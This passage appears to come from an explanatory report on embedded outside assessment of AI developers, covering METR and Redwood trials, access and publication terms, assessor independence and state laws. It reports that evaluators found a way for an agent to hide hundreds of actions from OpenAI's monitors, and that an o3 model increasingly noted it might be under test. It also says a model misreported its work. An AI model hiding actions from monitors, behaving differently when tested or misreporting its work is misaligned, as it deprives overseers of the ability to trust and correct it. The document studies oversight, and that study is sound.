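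The other was a trial of embedded assessment from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them on site and their OpenAI devices stayed in the building. They found a way for an agent to hide hundreds of its actions from the monitors, and a possible way for agents in Codex to act with a user's full permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards. The researchers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

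OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information from the summary. Unlike in some earlier work, they could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers cannot tell whether anything is missing. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the researchers said that the trial was not meant to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public and that they expected later assessments to be more open. Neither account describes a way for the findings to reach OpenAI's board or a regulator.

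### What an assessor needs to see, publish and report

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions: what assessors examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms protect them, what they publish, and whom they can alert.

On the first, they would start with the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models behave as intended throughout training. Checking behaviour during training can reveal things that tests of a finished model miss. During one stage of training, for example, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote that it might be under test rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent. A model could later stop writing such thoughts down but still behave differently under test.

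They favour a continuous presence because a company's systems change too fast for an occasional visit. A developer that decides when to invite assessors can choose times when it expects good results. Unannounced visits, which are normal in food hygiene and nuclear inspection, would prevent this but are harder to arrange. Whatever the schedule, they want written terms in place before work begins, covering the assessors' access, security duties, independence and protection from lawsuits.

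Assessors can test systems directly, question staff and read internal records. They need all three, because each can expose gaps in the others. Suppose an assessor reads in an internal record that a monitor catches nearly all bad behaviour. An engineer may mention that nobody tried the monitor on agents that delegate work to other agents, and the assessor can then test it on one. Charnock and colleagues propose giving assessors the same access as senior staff who do similar work, and requiring the developer to explain any refusal.

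Staff may tell an outsider about worries they have not raised with management, but they may also censor themselves or move sensitive discussions elsewhere. Self-censorship seems more likely at OpenAI after it dismissed three safety researchers, whatever its reasons. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

**Publishing findings.** Assessors might publish nothing, only a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report with the supporting evidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that merely embarrass it, and the assessors would state whether the cuts affect their conclusions. Anthropic's terms with METR are fairly close to this, while OpenAI's summer trial fell well short. Some agreements might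 also include an exit clause that lets the developer block publication. More companies might then take part, but the public would be least likely to see the worst findings.

METR's public report on the March trial describes no formal procedure for a case in which Anthropic refused to fix a flaw. Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors report first to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, and then take serious or unresolved problems to the board or another oversight body. The second step matters at Anthropic because the Responsible Scaling Officer also takes part in release decisions and could end up judging a complaint about their own decision.

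They would add a government body later, for cases in which the board fails to act. They would wait because companies may refuse to admit voluntary assessors who can report them to the state. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) had gone further in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, proposing that developers send government agencies information on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards before using it internally. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI later dismissed, was a co-author.

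### Confirmation or a second opinion

An outside assessor can make an internal warning much harder to dismiss. The staff who thought GPT-4o's April 2025 update felt off had only their own judgement to weigh against the users' ratings. If an independent tester had reported the same fault, executives could not have attributed it to one team's taste. They would also have risked embarrassment if they launched the update and the tester published its findings.

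But a second opinion can also help an executive ignore the first. Once she can learn about an AI system from outside assessors, she depends less on her own staff, which reduces their real authority in Aghion and Tirole's model. If the two teams disagree, she can follow whichever one supports the launch.

Suppose each team has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. An executive who launches only when both teams clear the model will release 4 per cent of dangerous models. If she launches when either team clears it, she will release 36 per cent, which is worse than relying on her own team. The developer could prevent this by deciding beforehand how to treat a disagreement.

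In practice the mistakes would not be independent, because the outsiders use much of the same evidence. METR (2026) noted that one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. Some of this had reached METR through other work, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report. If the internal tests were weak, METR could have read the results carefully and still reached the wrong conclusion, so its agreement would add little. Outsiders add more when they run their own tests, as METR did in March.

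The right to publish probably decides which effect is stronger. An executive who prefers the more lenient opinion takes a risk if the stricter assessor can tell the public. If she controls publication, she can cite a favourable review and keep an unfavourable one private. Anthropic's terms with METR should therefore strengthen internal evaluators who report what they find and weaken any who rely on withholding evidence. OpenAI's terms for its summer trial gave its evaluators much less support.

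Timing limits both effects. METR's *Updates* date its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report to 20 October and 5 November. Reviews this late can correct the record and influence the next decision, but not a launch that has already happened. METR also tests some models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

### Secrecy, funding and goodwill

Developers worry that assessors will take trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion include having employees watch the assessors at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026), but it had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes the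 attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

Charnock and colleagues reply that working on site is safer than sending secrets over the internet, and that a developer can require assessors to wait before joining a competitor. Some American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. An AI company's own engineers may be able to join a rival at once, so assessors could pose less risk than they do.

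Secrecy is a harder problem when the withheld information is itself evidence. Anthropic excludes model architecture from METR's access, yet a model's design can affect how much of its reasoning people can read, which was the concern about Astra. METR can still measure how well monitors work on a finished model, but it may be unable to explain a decline in their performance or predict the next one. Still, METR (2025) compared the full and public versions of an earlier Anthropic risk report and found the redactions justified on balance.

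An assessor paid by a developer has a reason to be lenient. METR takes no payment for this work, although companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It also secured about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, so losing one company's favour would not bankrupt it. Commercial assessors, however, may still be lenient because they want the next contract. Charnock and colleagues would rule out significant commercial ties to the developer and any payment that depends on the findings.

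METR cannot buy access, however, and Anthropic and OpenAI choose who assesses them. Amodei and OpenAI had both endorsed editorial independence in September. But on 5 October the companies were still seeking strict control over publications, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text. By 8 October Anthropic's position had reportedly softened. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking for full independence, broad access and protection from retaliation.

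A company that expelled an assessor for an unwelcome report would attract suspicion, which gives well-known assessors some protection, but it could more easily narrow their access gradually. Voluntary assessment also puts the companies that accept it at a disadvantage, because courts can demand the assessors' records, and a company that never invited assessors has none to hand over. An American court, for example, made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a security breach.

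### Duties that do not depend on an invitation

State laws are beginning to require some of this information. Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will make large developers hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements. The developer still chooses the auditor, and the auditor does not have to assess whether a particular release was wise.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The state will depend on the developer to recognise an incident, and will usually hear of it after the decision that led to it.

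California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, affects evaluators more directly. Large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. The company writes the summary, so it can choose what to stress. But the law also forbids retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues with the power to act. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and normally share them with officers and directors every quarter.

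This part of the law therefore gives evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic a legal way to bypass the chief executive, but it does not give one to METR's staff, who are not employees of either company. Even for employees, the protections are narrow. A model that misreports its work, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, may not pose a danger large enough for the law to apply, and the protections do not cover an evaluator who takes the same evidence to a journalist or an outside researcher.
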